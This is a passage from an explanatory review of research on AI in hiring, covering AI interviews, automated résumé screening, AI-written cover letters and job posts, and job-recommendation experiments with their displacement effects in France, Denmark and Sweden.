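interviews. Jabarian and Henkel assume a set-up cost of $10,000 and estimate that a recruiter's interview costs about $2.48 in the Philippines. With AI interviews at $1.30 each, the firm breaks even after about 8,500 interviews, and at $3.03 it never does. In a high-wage country, where they put a recruiter's interview at $6.37, the cheaper AI pays for itself after about 2,000. The formula leaves out any extra time that recruiters need to review a conversation they did not take part in.

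The software crashed in 7% of its interviews, and another 5% ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI. The 12% gain in offers already accounts for these losses.

Even so, 78% of the applicants who made a choice picked the AI, probably in large part because it could interview them immediately. The procedure may also have nudged them, because the AI called applicants who did not respond to the initial offer of a choice, explained how it worked and then asked them to choose. Those who picked the AI had slightly lower test scores, averaging 3.1 out of 6 in English compared with 3.4 for those who picked a recruiter. In a follow-up survey, which only 14% of those invited completed, applicants in the two assigned groups were about equally willing to recommend the firm, though they found the AI less natural to talk to.

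### What 210 finalists can show

At PSG, the AI interview replaced an interview by a recruiter. Aka and colleagues studied whether an AI interview before the recruiter's usual screening led to better shortlists.

In their first experiment, they took 1,108 applicants who had completed the AI interview for four kinds of technical job and randomly divided them between recruiters with and without the AI report. Of the 140 who became finalists, 46% of those chosen with the report passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it, the rates mentioned earlier. The difference is 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 34 points, so the report probably helped, but the improvement could be negligible or very large.

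The other experiment took place in a live hiring process for a junior programming job with 34,493 applicants. The platform invited 25,536 of them to an AI interview and sent the other 8,957 straight to conventional screening. Recruiters then chose 35 finalists from each group, and 19 from the AI interview group passed the final interview, compared with 12 from the other group. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of 11.8 and a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 43, which includes zero. The estimate is imprecise despite the large number of applicants because only 70 people reached the final interview.

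The two experiments did not measure quite the same effect. Combining them as if they had gives a gain of about 18 points, with an interval from 5 to 32. In the live process, recruiters had nearly three times as many applicants to choose from in the AI group, which alone could have added up to 4.5 points in one of the researchers' simulations. The AI group's finalists had also all been willing to sit through the interview, so they may have been keener.

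Aka and colleagues also report larger gains, of 29 and 26 points, after adjusting for differences between the finalists. For example, recruiters with the AI report chose people with lower résumé scores. The adjusted figures estimate how much better the finalists would have done than others with similar résumés, so the unadjusted figures are closer to what an employer would gain.

Each recruiter in the first experiment worked either with the report or without it, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the recruiters. The résumé score was a weak comparison because it bunched many good candidates near its maximum, and a ranker trained on past hires might have separated them better. Two of the four authors, Ansari and Yazdani, are affiliated with micro1, which makes both the interview and the résumé score. The hiring managers didn't know which group each candidate came from, which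 protects the pass rates from some bias, but the samples were small. The researchers also didn't observe how anyone performed after being hired.

The benefit is probably smaller for experienced candidates. When Aka and colleagues added the AI report to their model of past candidates, the share of pairs the model ranked correctly rose from 62% to 79% for junior jobs, but only from 78% to 86% for other jobs.

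*A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment by Avery and colleagues, used one-way interviews, in which applicants record answers to fixed questions. AI software and professional recruiters both scored about 1,000 of these interviews. A year later, applicants one standard deviation higher on the AI's score were 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' score. With both scores in the same calculation, the AI's advantage was 6 points with a standard error of 3.3, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI's score predicted who found a new job better than the recruiters' score did, but still poorly, explaining only about 2% of the variation.

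### Who drops out

About 75% of the people micro1 invited did not complete the interview. Some would have lost interest anyway, but Aka and colleagues had no comparison group to show how many. Avery and colleagues, who had a comparison group, advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. In the other groups, 68% of applicants assigned a live video interview with a person stayed in the process, as did 40% of those assigned a recorded one-way interview.

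AI was not the main deterrent. Applicants knew whether software or people would assess their recordings, and completion was 3 points lower with software, a gap that could be due to chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered completion by 6 points. Women were 5 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, although they were just as likely to click the link.

Avery and colleagues conclude that recorded interviews deter the most qualified applicants. That is true in the sense that many of them leave, but their completion rates are close to everyone else's:

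| Applicants | Clicked the link | Live interview | Recorded interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 68% | 40% |
| Postgraduate degree | 88% | 77% | 41% |
| Top 10% by experience | 89% | 78% | 36% |
| Top 10% by résumé score | 92% | 71% | 44% |

Only the most experienced applicants dropped out noticeably more than average. The figures for live interviews are rough because only 94 people were invited to one, and a tenth of that is about nine. Aka and colleagues cite this study and describe the deterrence as concentrated among the most qualified, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

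Aka and colleagues attribute dropping out to lower motivation. They checked applicants' LinkedIn profiles five months after the live experiment began. Of the applicants who had finished the AI interview but failed it, 21% listed a new job, compared with 16% of those who had not finished. Neither group had advanced, so they took the gap to reflect how hard people were looking for work. It may also partly reflect who keeps their profile up to date. Résumé score, education, experience and gender together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out.

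The two accounts are compatible. Dropouts can be about as well qualified as those who stay and still want the job less, perhaps because they already have a good one. Avery and colleagues suggest that an applicant finishes an interview if

chance of success × value of the job − cost of the interview ≥ value of the alternatives

In the live experiment, 6,403 people completed the AI interview and 19 passed the final interview, or about one in 340. For someone who values 40 minutes at $10, taking part was worthwhile only if the job was worth at least $3,400 more than their alternatives. An unemployed programmer would probably take part, but an employed one hoping for a slightly better position might sensibly decline, whatever their ability.

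As with filters, these losses matter most to an employer with few suitable applicants. If three suitable applicants each have a 40% chance of finishing a recorded interview, the chance that at least one finishes is 78%. It rises to 97% if each has a 68% chance of finishing a live interview instead. An employer with a hard-to-fill vacancy could therefore lower its fill rate by adding an automated interview, even if the interview identifies good candidates very accurately.

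### Fifty-three hours for one

AI interviews also shift time spent on screening from recruiters to applicants. Aka and colleagues calculate that applicants in the live experiment spent 4,170 hours on AI interviews. They estimate that the interviews cut recruiters' work from about 160 hours to 82, assuming that recruiters review applications in batches of 200 until they fill the 35 final interview slots. Applicants therefore spent about 53 hours for each hour that recruiters saved.

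At $55 an hour, the employer saves about $4,300, or about $1 for each of the applicants' 4,170 hours. If an applicant's time is worth more than that, the arrangement wastes more than it saves, unless the better shortlist is worth a lot. The employer has little reason to notice, because it does not pay for those hours. The problem was much smaller at PSG, because applicants would have had an interview anyway and the AI's median call lasted under ten minutes.

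Because an extra AI interview costs little, an employer may invite everyone, and applicants seem to suspect this. In a separate survey experiment, Avery and colleagues showed 606 people with relevant skills an invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. Those invited to a recorded interview guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for a live interview, and rated the process as less fair. Participants told that 75% of applicants had been invited rated their likelihood of completing the interview at 6.5 out of 10, compared with 8.5 among those told that only 3% had been invited. An employer could therefore screen résumés first, invite only the people it might realistically hire, and tell them how few applicants were invited.

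## How applicants respond to automated screening

Applicants can use a language model to write a cover letter for a particular job in seconds, so it takes little effort to apply for jobs they are unlikely to get. As applications pile up, employers rely more on software to sort them. Applicants then adapt to the software, for instance by asking a chatbot to work the advertisement's terms into their résumé. Scores become a less reliable guide to who is suitable. Each application also has a lower chance of success, which gives jobseekers a reason to send even more.

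### More applications for the same jobs

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) cites a company figure from LinkedIn, which sells recruitment services, that job applications rose 45% in a year. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses more detailed records from Freelancer.com, an online market for short remote projects. Small coding jobs there attracted an average of 28.9 applications before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and 62.7 from then until July 2024. Employers filled jobs at 97% of the earlier rate, so an application's chance of success fell by more than half. Clicks and scrolling suggest that employers considered about 12 applications per job before the release and 17 after. Galdin says in the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that around 60 applications can arrive within a few minutes.

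AI does not explain all of this growth. In the later period, about 46% more people applied for these jobs, and each sent 23% more applications on average. There were also 17% fewer jobs, partly because that period was three months shorter. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot show how many of the additional people applied because it had become easier.

The cost to an employer depends on who the extra applicants are. Suppose the wholesaler's 150 applicants include six suitable people, and filling the accounts job is worth $2,000. If the pool doubles but still contains only six suitable people, Horton's model gives these results:

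| | 150 applicants, $50 per assessment | 300 applicants, $50 per assessment | 300 applicants, $25 per assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share suitable | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Assessments per suitable person | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Number worth assessing | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| Chance of a hire | 39% | 0% | 38% |
| Total screening cost | $600 | $0 | $600 |

In the larger pool, even the first assessment has an expected return of only $40 (2% of $2,000). Each assessment costs $50, so the wholesaler does better to ignore the applications and ask its staff for referrals. Software that halves the screening cost makes the applications worth reading again, but the wholesaler then spends the same amount and has almost the same chance of a hire as when 150 people applied. An experiment with the larger pool would show a large benefit from the software, even though it only offsets the harm from the extra applications.

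### Corrected spelling and the 8% gain

Better writing can still help both applicants and employers. In June and July 2021, an online labour market offered automated writing help to a random half of the people registering as freelancers. The tool underlined problems with spelling, grammar and style and suggested corrections, but jobseekers wrote the text themselves. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) found that those offered help were 8% more likely to get a job (95% confidence interval: 3% to 13%). They did not send more applications or ask for higher pay, so the gain came from how employers responded to their profiles.

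The experiment included 480,948 people, but fewer than half finished registering, and the main estimates cover the roughly 195,000 whom the platform approved. Approval rates were the same with and without the tool. The published version, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, reports the same 8%. (Wiles and van Inwegen are the same person.)

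Two views could explain why employers prefer well-written résumés. On the "signalling view", careful writing is evidence of a capable worker, so a tool that lets anyone write carefully will mislead employers. On the "clarity view", good writing just makes the facts easier to find. If Joan Pratt applies to a wholesaler and buries her experience with bank reconciliations in a long, misspelled sentence, correcting the sentence helps the wholesaler notice that experience.

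Employers privately gave almost the same ratings to freelancers who had the tool and those who did not, averaging 8.84 and 8.835 out of 10. Under the signalling view, they should have been disappointed with the extra people they hired, so van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the clarity view. They calculate that they would probably have detected a difference if the additional hires had been 0.2 standard deviations worse.

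The experiment gives good evidence that corrections help people get work, but the ratings look like weaker evidence that employers lose nothing. An 8% rise in hiring means that the additional hires made up only about 7% of all hires in the group with the tool. The confidence interval for that group's average rating goes down to 8.74. If the other hires were unaffected, the additional ones could have scored about 1.3 points lower than the rest and the average would still fall within the interval.

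### What a tailored letter used to show

A cover letter can be informative because of the effort it takes. In the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, an action reveals ability if it is easier for capable people than for others. A good programmer can read a job post and quickly write a sensible paragraph about the task, while a poor one would need much longer and may decide the job is not worth the effort.

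Galdin and Silbert tested this on about 61,000 coding jobs, using a language model to score how well each cover letter fitted the job post. Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters, and those hired with more tailored letters were more likely to complete the job successfully. A letter that scored one standard deviation above average raised the chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when the average bid was $149.

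By spring 2024, the same improvement was worth only $15. This comparison understates the change because scores had become more spread out; employers put about 65% less weight on each point of the score. Tailored letters no longer predicted successful work. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

Galdin and Silbert isolated the effect of losing this signal by simulating a market in which letters carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, but the share of jobs filled fell by only 1.5%. The model was fitted to data from before ChatGPT, and nobody has observed changes of that size in who gets hired. The results do show how a fill rate could stay almost constant while the selection of workers gets worse.

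Cui and colleagues studied the AI writing tool that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. Freelancers wrote 16.8% of the cover letters with the tool, and submitted over three-quarters of those within a minute of clicking its button. In the version of the paper revised in November 2026, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52% after the launch, with a fall of 70% for letters written with the tool and 36% for letters written without it. Employers could not see who had used the tool, so applicants who tailored their own letters lost much of the benefit.

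Employers shifted their attention from letters to freelancers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake. The link between a freelancer's score and getting a reply grew 22% stronger, which favours established workers over newcomers. The shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire and completed work did not change noticeably. Employers with previous hiring experience on the site discounted letters more than first-time employers did.

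These percentages describe changes in a fairly weak relationship. Even before the tool arrived, tailoring explained less than 0.03% of the variation in who got a reply. Individual replies are hard to predict when each job attracts about 50 applicants, so even a useful signal can explain little of the variation, but letters were never a reliable guide on their own. GPT-4 was released a month before the tool, so some of the change may be due to employers hearing about AI in general. Losing the letter as a signal could matter more where employers cannot look up past ratings, as with school-leavers.

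### How both findings can be right

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, offer a model in which AI can make applications either more or less informative. The quality of an application is

s = a + e + G · g + ε

where a is effort, e is expertise, G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if not, g is how much AI improves that person's writing, and ε is chance. The employer wants to know e but sees only s. If AI helps novices more than experts, their applications become harder to tell apart. If it helps experts much more, the difference becomes clearer.

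In an invented example, letters get marks out of 10, and each mark includes a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points:

| Writers | Expert's average mark | Novice's average mark | Chance that the expert gets the higher mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, without AI | 7 | 4 | 86% |
| Fluent, with AI | 8 | 7 | 64% |
| Second language, without AI | 4 | 3 | 64% |
| Second language, with AI | 8 | 4 | 92% |

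AI helps experts writing in a second language express knowledge they would otherwise struggle to convey, while novices have little knowledge to express. Screening accuracy falls even if AI helps experts and novices equally on average, because the benefit varies from person to person, which adds noise.

To test the model, Cowgill and colleagues had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with or without ChatGPT, then compared evaluators' judgments with the writers' experience. Access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% and their demand for more expensive evidence, such as background checks, by 6% to 9%. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, ChatGPT helped experts significantly more than novices, and evaluators became more accurate.

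This fits the résumé experiment, in which only 18% of the approved jobseekers came from English-speaking countries. Language cannot be the whole explanation, since tailored letters still lost their value in Galdin and Silbert's study, where about half of the freelancers in the early data were from India and Pakistan. The kind of help also matters. A spelling tool keeps the jobseeker's own account of their experience, whereas a tool that writes a letter from a job post can suggest interest and understanding that the applicant doesn't have.

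The benefit of writing help also depends on how many applicants have it. In 2021, half of the newcomers got the writing tool and competed partly against established freelancers, so employers had little reason to read profiles differently. By 2024, anyone could generate a tailored letter, and employers knew it. The 8% gain is the advantage of having help that many rivals lack, and some of it would probably disappear if everyone had that help.

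Using a language model may not help even the individual applicant. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. A draft of the paper by Abbas Nejad adds that the models removed grammatical errors but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. That would counteract the gain in clarity that the older spelling tool seems to have produced.

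### Machine-written text and invented applicants

Screening software may judge an application's style differently from a human reader. The ChatGPT résumés in Privacy International's tests scored higher on both platforms, but they were also better tailored to the job, which may explain the higher scores. Simulations provide more direct evidence that screening models favour their own writing. According to BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market*, a bank's summary of research, simulated candidates who used the same language model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist.

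If the usual chance of reaching a shortlist is 10%, an increase of that size would raise it to between 12% and 16%. The shortlist has a fixed length, so applicants who wrote their own résumés or used a different model would lose places. Simulations do not show how often this happens in real hiring, where recruiters also read some of the résumés and applicants rarely know which model the employer uses. An employer can check its own system by having several models rewrite the same résumés without changing the facts and comparing the scores.

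Some applicants are not who they claim to be. US prosecutors have described schemes in which North Korean IT workers used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies. It is unclear how common fake applications are. On the platform that van Inwegen and colleagues studied, staff rejected about 10% of completed profiles in 2021, usually because they failed fraud checks or were empty, so the share caught as fakes was smaller.

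Even a few fake applicants can cause trouble if software ranks applicants by their text, because someone who invents a résumé can match every requirement. Suppose nine of the wholesaler's 300 applicants are fake and all score near the top. They are 3% of the pool but more than a third of the 24 people the wholesaler assesses. Checking identities before interviews would help more than refining the match score.

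### Vague advertisements attract more applications

Employers' writing has become less informative in much the same way. In Wiles and Horton's experiment, described earlier, employers who were offered an AI-written draft posted more jobs but made no more hires. The experiment ran in June and July 2023 with 181,962 employers who were new to the site. Those offered the draft could describe a job in a sentence or two and get a full advertisement, and 75% of them used the option.

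Wiles and Horton (2024), in *More, but Worse*, reported that employers offered the AI-written draft were 18% less likely to hire for their first job post. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* gives a more recent figure of 15%. Both figures are based on hires per posted job, and the extra posts alone would lower that rate by about 16%, enough to account for the 15% drop.

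According to the 2024 draft, AI also made some serious employers less likely to hire, because it replaced the effort they would have put into writing a precise description. Total hires did not rise, so if any of the extra posts led to a hire, other posts must have led to fewer. But the percentages alone do not show how often this happened.

Employers offered an AI draft received 5% more applications per post than the control group, and 106,565 more in total, so applicants did not avoid the weaker advertisements. Jobseekers had treated a long, detailed advertisement as a sign that the employer was serious. This worked when length took effort, but the AI drafts were all roughly the same length, and the posts on which employers spent the least time attracted more applicants. In the 2025 version, Wiles and Horton estimate that jobseekers lost six times as much per post as employers saved in writing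 time.

### Being told that an algorithm chose you

Making it easier to apply increases the number of applications, but some people hold back from applying when they learn that software is involved. Bana and Boudreau (2023), in *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, emailed 4,534 students at a US university about short paid projects that matched their LinkedIn profiles. Some emails attributed the match to an AI algorithm, some to the employer, and some gave no source. Both explanations were true, because employers had picked keywords and software had searched the profiles for them.

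Attributing the match to AI lowered the share of students who clicked on the job by 2.3 percentage points, or about 28% of the average click rate of 8.2%. (The draft's introduction mistakenly gives the drop as 8.2 points.) Naming the employer made no difference. The drop was largest among students outside science and technology, at 4.8 points, but the gap between them and other students could be due to chance.

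Students may dislike algorithms or expect worse matches from them. They may also expect more competition, because software can contact thousands of people as easily as ten. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, apparently a later version of the study with 4,562 jobseekers, again found that participation was about a quarter lower when the use of an algorithm was disclosed. It links this response to jobseekers' expectations about match quality, the information used and the amount of competition. These links were strongest among people with science and technology backgrounds, which suggests that they were working out their chances rather than reacting to an unfamiliar technology.

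An employer that discloses its use of AI would need to invite about a third more people to get the same number of responses, which would confirm the suspicion that it invites everyone. The loss of responses may be minor for short projects aimed at students, but it matters more for a vacancy with only a handful of suitable candidates. The oDesk recommendations might have filled fewer jobs if the invitations had mentioned the software.

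### Paying to stand out

Paying for a prominent place might show that an applicant is serious if written applications no longer do. Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets*, studied an online labour market that let freelancers bid, in the site's own currency, for one of the top three places in an employer's list of applicants. The site randomly varied whether employers saw the usual list, the paid applications at the top with a label, or the paid applications at the top without one.

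The applicants who paid were stronger candidates to begin with. Among employers who saw the usual list, which didn't show who had paid, these applicants had about a 3% chance of getting the job, compared with 1.5% for everyone else. Moving them to the top and labelling them raised their chance by 41%, to about 4.2%. Position accounted for about 80% of that increase and the label for 20%, so the payment worked mostly as advertising and partly as a signal.

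Paid places made interviews more likely but did not improve a candidate's chances after the interview. Weak applicants therefore have less reason to pay. If a job is worth $500 to an applicant, raising their chance of getting it from 3% to 4.2% is worth $6. If a weaker applicant's 0.5% chance also rises by 40%, the increase is worth only $1, so a price of $3 would attract the stronger applicant and put off the weaker one. A flat price also puts off good applicants who are short of money, who may need the job most.

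Employers who saw paid applications hired more of the applicants who had paid and fewer of those who had not. They did not hire more people overall, hire faster or report better work.

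## Whether one employer's gain is a gain for the labour market

The paid places moved jobs from some freelancers to others without adding any. Hiring software can likewise move hires from one employer to another. If a tool helps the wholesaler hire Joan Pratt a week before a garage across town would have made her an offer, the wholesaler fills its vacancy, the garage doesn't, and the town has the same number of people in work. Economists call it displacement when one employer or jobseeker gains and another loses as a result. Bartik and Stuart make market-wide effects one of three priorities for new research because a policy that helps some jobseekers may hurt others.

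### How an experiment can find a gain that isn't there

Suppose an online market has 1,000 vacancies and 100 available workers, each of whom will take one job. Without any tool, employers fill 10% of the vacancies. A researcher then shows recommendations to a random half of the employers, and this helps them hire ten workers whom the other half would otherwise have hired. The treated employers now fill 60 of their 500 vacancies (12%) and the untreated ones fill 40 (8%). The experiment appears to show a gain of 4 percentage points, or 50%, but employers still make 100 hires in total.

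Random assignment has worked here, but the untreated employers no longer show what would have happened without the tool, because treated employers have taken workers they would otherwise have hired. Each worker who switches adds a hire to one group and removes one from the other, which widens the gap between the groups by two hires. If only five of the ten had come from untreated employers, and the other five would otherwise have found no work, the fill rates would be 12% for treated employers and 9% for untreated ones. The apparent gain would be a third, but the real gain across both groups would be 5%.

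Nobody knows how often treated employers on oDesk hired workers whom other employers would otherwise have hired, because Horton looked for crowd-out only among applicants for the same vacancy. The experiment covered only employers posting their first job, so many of the employers losing workers would have been outside it. In that case, the measured gain would be about right for the treated employers but too high for the market as a whole.

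Displacement can sometimes match workers to jobs better. For example, a programmer may leave a job that any beginner could do for one that needs their skills, and their former employer may then hire a beginner. Researchers can't detect this benefit by comparing fill rates, so they have to study the whole market.

### Two ways to detect displacement

One way is to vary the share of employers or jobseekers who get the tool from one local market to another. In the example above, a treated vacancy is one and a half times as likely to get a worker as an untreated one. If that ratio holds however many employers have the tool, the results are:

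| Employers with the tool | Fill rate with the tool | Fill rate without it | Overall fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.0% | 10% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 10% |
| 90% | 10.3% | 6.9% | 10% |
| All | 10.0% | – | 10% |

The tool seems to raise the fill rate by 50% in every market where only some employers have it. Only by comparing markets can researchers see that employers without the tool fill fewer of their vacancies as it spreads, and that the total number filled stays the same. Researchers therefore try to include some markets where nobody gets the tool, which they call super controls. However, the precision of the comparison depends heavily on the number of separate markets, and a small country may have fewer than a hundred.

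The other way is to randomise both sides, so that only some jobseekers see recommendations and only some vacancies can appear in them. Jobseekers who see no recommendations should apply to promoted and unpromoted vacancies just as they did before. If they now have less success with the promoted ones, the extra applicants must be the cause. This design measures congestion, in which too many applications go to the same vacancy, without needing separate towns. It can miss wider displacement, for instance when a firm fills one job and cancels another.

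### Emails about firms that are likely to hire

The largest such experiments have sent recommendations to jobseekers instead of to employers. France's public employment service runs a website called La Bonne Boîte ("the right firm"), which uses past hiring records to predict which firms will hire in each occupation, whether or not they have advertised. In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) studied 800,297 registered jobseekers in 94 local markets. In November and December 2019, a random two-thirds of them received emails with links to up to eight of these firms.

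About 19% of the jobseekers found work over the next four months, and the emails had no detectable effect on that share (p = 0.42). Hiring on short-term contracts rose by 0.14 percentage points, a relative increase of about 1%, which could also be due to chance (p = 0.09).

Applications to the recommended firms succeeded 2.7 times as often as applications to the average firm on the site, or about once in 143 compared with once in 386. This ratio compares the firms and does not measure the effect of the emails. Jobseekers would have applied to 6.2% of the recommended firms anyway, and the emails raised that to 7.3%. A recommendation increased the chance of a match between a particular person and a particular firm by 18%, but that chance was so low to begin with that it took nearly 14,000 recommendations to produce one extra match.

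The average firm on the site is also a poor guide to where people normally apply. *The Potential of Recommender Systems on the Labor Market* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024), a later presentation with slightly revised figures, estimates that about one in 210 of jobseekers' ordinary applications succeeded, compared with one in 150 applications to recommended firms. Applications to recommended firms were therefore only about 1.4 times as likely to succeed. Both estimates are rough because they rely on jobseekers' survey answers.

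An early draft, *Directing job search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2020), reports that for four weeks the website displayed a random group of firms first and hid the rest or put them at the bottom of the list. The displayed firms made 4% more hires on permanent contracts, a result that was only marginally significant. As in the invented comparison above, some of the 4% may be hires that the other firms lost, because jobseekers who would have found those firms may have applied to the displayed ones instead.

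The team also tested for congestion by recommending some firms to about 41 jobseekers each and others to about 85. Applications succeeded 0.77% of the time at the first group of firms and 0.66% at the second (p = 0.09). But few people acted on the emails, so the second group received only about 4% more applications. Even if those firms had made no extra hires, their success rate should have dropped by only about 4%, but the estimated drop is 13%. Some congestion is plausible, but much of the difference must be due to chance. A comparison with local markets outside the experiment was too imprecise to show whether other jobseekers lost out.

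### When everyone gets the same advice

Denmark provides the clearest evidence that a successful small programme can fail when it expands. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on the national job portal, which people on unemployment benefit must visit at least once a week. The experiment began in March 2019 and included 92,098 people. One group saw up to three alternative occupations, chosen because unemployed people from similar occupations had recently moved into them. A second group saw the number of nearby vacancies in the occupations they had already listed, and a third saw both.

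Altmann and colleagues gave this advice to about 60% of jobseekers in 44 municipalities, about 90% in another 44 and none in the remaining 10. Because people also look for work in nearby towns, the researchers measured the share of jobseekers who received advice in each municipality and its neighbours combined. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how each group's earnings over the following year differed from those of jobseekers who received no advice in areas where at most half were advised. The differences are percentages of average earnings.

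| Share of local jobseekers with advice | No advice | Occupations | Vacancy numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 0 | +8.7% | +8.5% | +7.8% |
| 50% to 75% | +2.3% | +3.1% | +4.3% | +2.3% |
| Over 75% | +2.0% | +0.7% | +1.5% | +1.5% |

Advice helped jobseekers as long as few of them had it. Where more than three-quarters had it, they earned about the same as people without it. Advising more people harmed others who had received advice, whereas some older job-search programmes harmed the people they left out. Those without advice may have gained a little because their competitors went elsewhere, but the evidence for that is weak.

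The likely reason is that people with similar backgrounds got similar suggestions. Suppose 20 unemployed shop assistants live near a hospital with five openings for receptionists. If four of them learn that shop assistants often become receptionists, all four may get jobs. If all 20 learn it, at least 15 won't get one of these jobs, and they may have neglected applications for shop work. Application records fit this explanation, since in areas where most people had advice, those with it applied to occupations where they competed more with one another.

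An ordinary comparison of people with and without advice would have missed this. Across the whole country, suggesting occupations had no significant effect on average earnings after a year, and showing vacancy numbers raised them by 1.9%. If the advice works best for a limited group, a policymaker would have been wrong to dismiss it because of those figures, or to adopt it nationally after a pilot in a few towns showed a gain of nearly 9%.

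The 9% is uncertain. For the occupational advice, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 14%, and only a minority of the jobseekers lived in areas where at most half got advice. Those areas might also have differed in other ways, but among people unemployed a year earlier, before the experiment, earnings were not significantly related to the share later assigned advice in their area.

### Personal lists on Sweden's job board

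A Swedish experiment found much less congestion. It ran on Platsbanken, the public employment service's job board, which carries almost all of the country's advertised vacancies. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, built a system that suggested vacancies viewed by other people who had clicked on the same advertisements as the user. From April 2021 to March 2022, a random half of 1.9 million users saw these suggestions. The experiment also excluded a random half of its 605,000 vacancies from all suggestions.

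The researchers could link about 245,000 of the users to employment records. Those who saw suggestions had about 0.7% higher employment within six months. Suggesting a vacancy raised the user's chance of working at that workplace by 10%. Le Barbanchon and colleagues put these effects at 0.6% and 5% in an undated abstract, apparently from a different version of the study, so the second figure depends a good deal on the method.

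The total gain is smaller than the 10%, because some of those users would otherwise have taken a similar job that the system had selected but the experiment kept hidden. Counting both shown and hidden vacancies, the chance of a match rose by only 2%. Le Barbanchon and colleagues estimate that the additional applications would have raised matches by 3.1% if they had been as successful as users' usual ones. Their lower success rate reduced that gain by about 1 percentage point, and congestion reduced it by only another 0.05 points.

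The results for employers are less encouraging. Vacancies that could appear on the lists received 2% more applications, but the firms that posted them did not hire significantly more people. The data may have been too noisy to reveal a small increase in hiring, or some users may have taken jobs that other jobseekers would have got. The experiment included super-control markets in its last five months and found no large displacement among employers. This is only mildly reassuring, because the gain was so small that even complete displacement would be hard to detect.

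Sweden's lists differed from Denmark's advice in ways that might explain the contrast. The Swedish lists named individual vacancies, and two people in the same occupation could get different ones. The system excluded any vacancy with more than 200 clicks in the past 30 days, which removed roughly the most popular 15%. Suggestions had larger effects for less popular vacancies, as one would expect if competition matters. But the Swedish gains were far smaller than those in the Danish areas where few people had advice, so the two experiments do not prove that personal lists solve the problem.

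Two other trials suggest that recommendations may do little for many people, even before counting any displacement. Belot, Kircher and Muller, in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, suggested new occupations to long-term unemployed people in the UK. The effects on finding a stable job and reaching an earnings threshold were positive, and significant among those who searched at least once. Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, in *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, encouraged some of 212,277 people in France to use a website with personal job-search tips. The encouragement modestly changed their search methods, and Behaghel and colleagues summarise the trial as finding no effect on employment.

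### Spreading recommendations out

Most recommenders rank vacancies separately for each user, which sends people to the same vacancies. Suppose a wholesaler and a garage each have one opening, and 12 bookkeepers each get one recommendation. Each bookkeeper has a 25% chance of suiting the wholesaler and a 20% chance of suiting the garage. A system that gives everyone their best match sends all 12 to the wholesaler. By Horton's screening formula, the wholesaler then has a 97% chance of filling its job, but the garage gets no applicants.

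If the system sends six applicants to each employer, the wholesaler's chance of a hire falls to 82% and the garage's increases to 74%. The expected number of hires rises from 0.97 to 1.56. The seventh applicant to the wholesaler would have added only about 4 percentage points to its chance, while the first applicant to the garage adds 20.

The French team built this reasoning into its system. For every pair of jobseeker i and firm j, it chose a probability πᵢⱼ of recommending the firm to that person. According to Behaghel and colleagues, it set these probabilities to maximise the expected total number of hires,

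E_π [ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ ]

where Hᵢⱼ is 1 if firm j hires jobseeker i and 0 if it does not. In their model, the chance of a hire is the product of three things:

P(i applies to j) × q(Aⱼ / Vⱼ) × P(j hires i after screening)

Here Aⱼ is the number of people who apply to the firm, Vⱼ is the number of hires the website predicts it will make, and q is the chance that the firm screens any one application. As applicants per predicted hire increase, q falls, so sending another person to a popular firm adds less value. The system then draws the recommendations at random using the chosen probabilities, so two people with identical profiles can receive different lists.

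Spreading people out gives some of them less suitable recommendations. The other two probabilities in the formula fall as the job gets further from the person's own occupation. In the experiment, applications to neighbouring occupations succeeded about a third less often than those in the jobseeker's own, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The experiment compared people who got emails with people who didn't. It did not test the system against one that ignores congestion, so it doesn't show how many more hires the spreading produced.

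Newer research has concentrated on what is best for the individual user. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, ran two experiments with the French employment service and propose ranking vacancies by

value = p · σ · log(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

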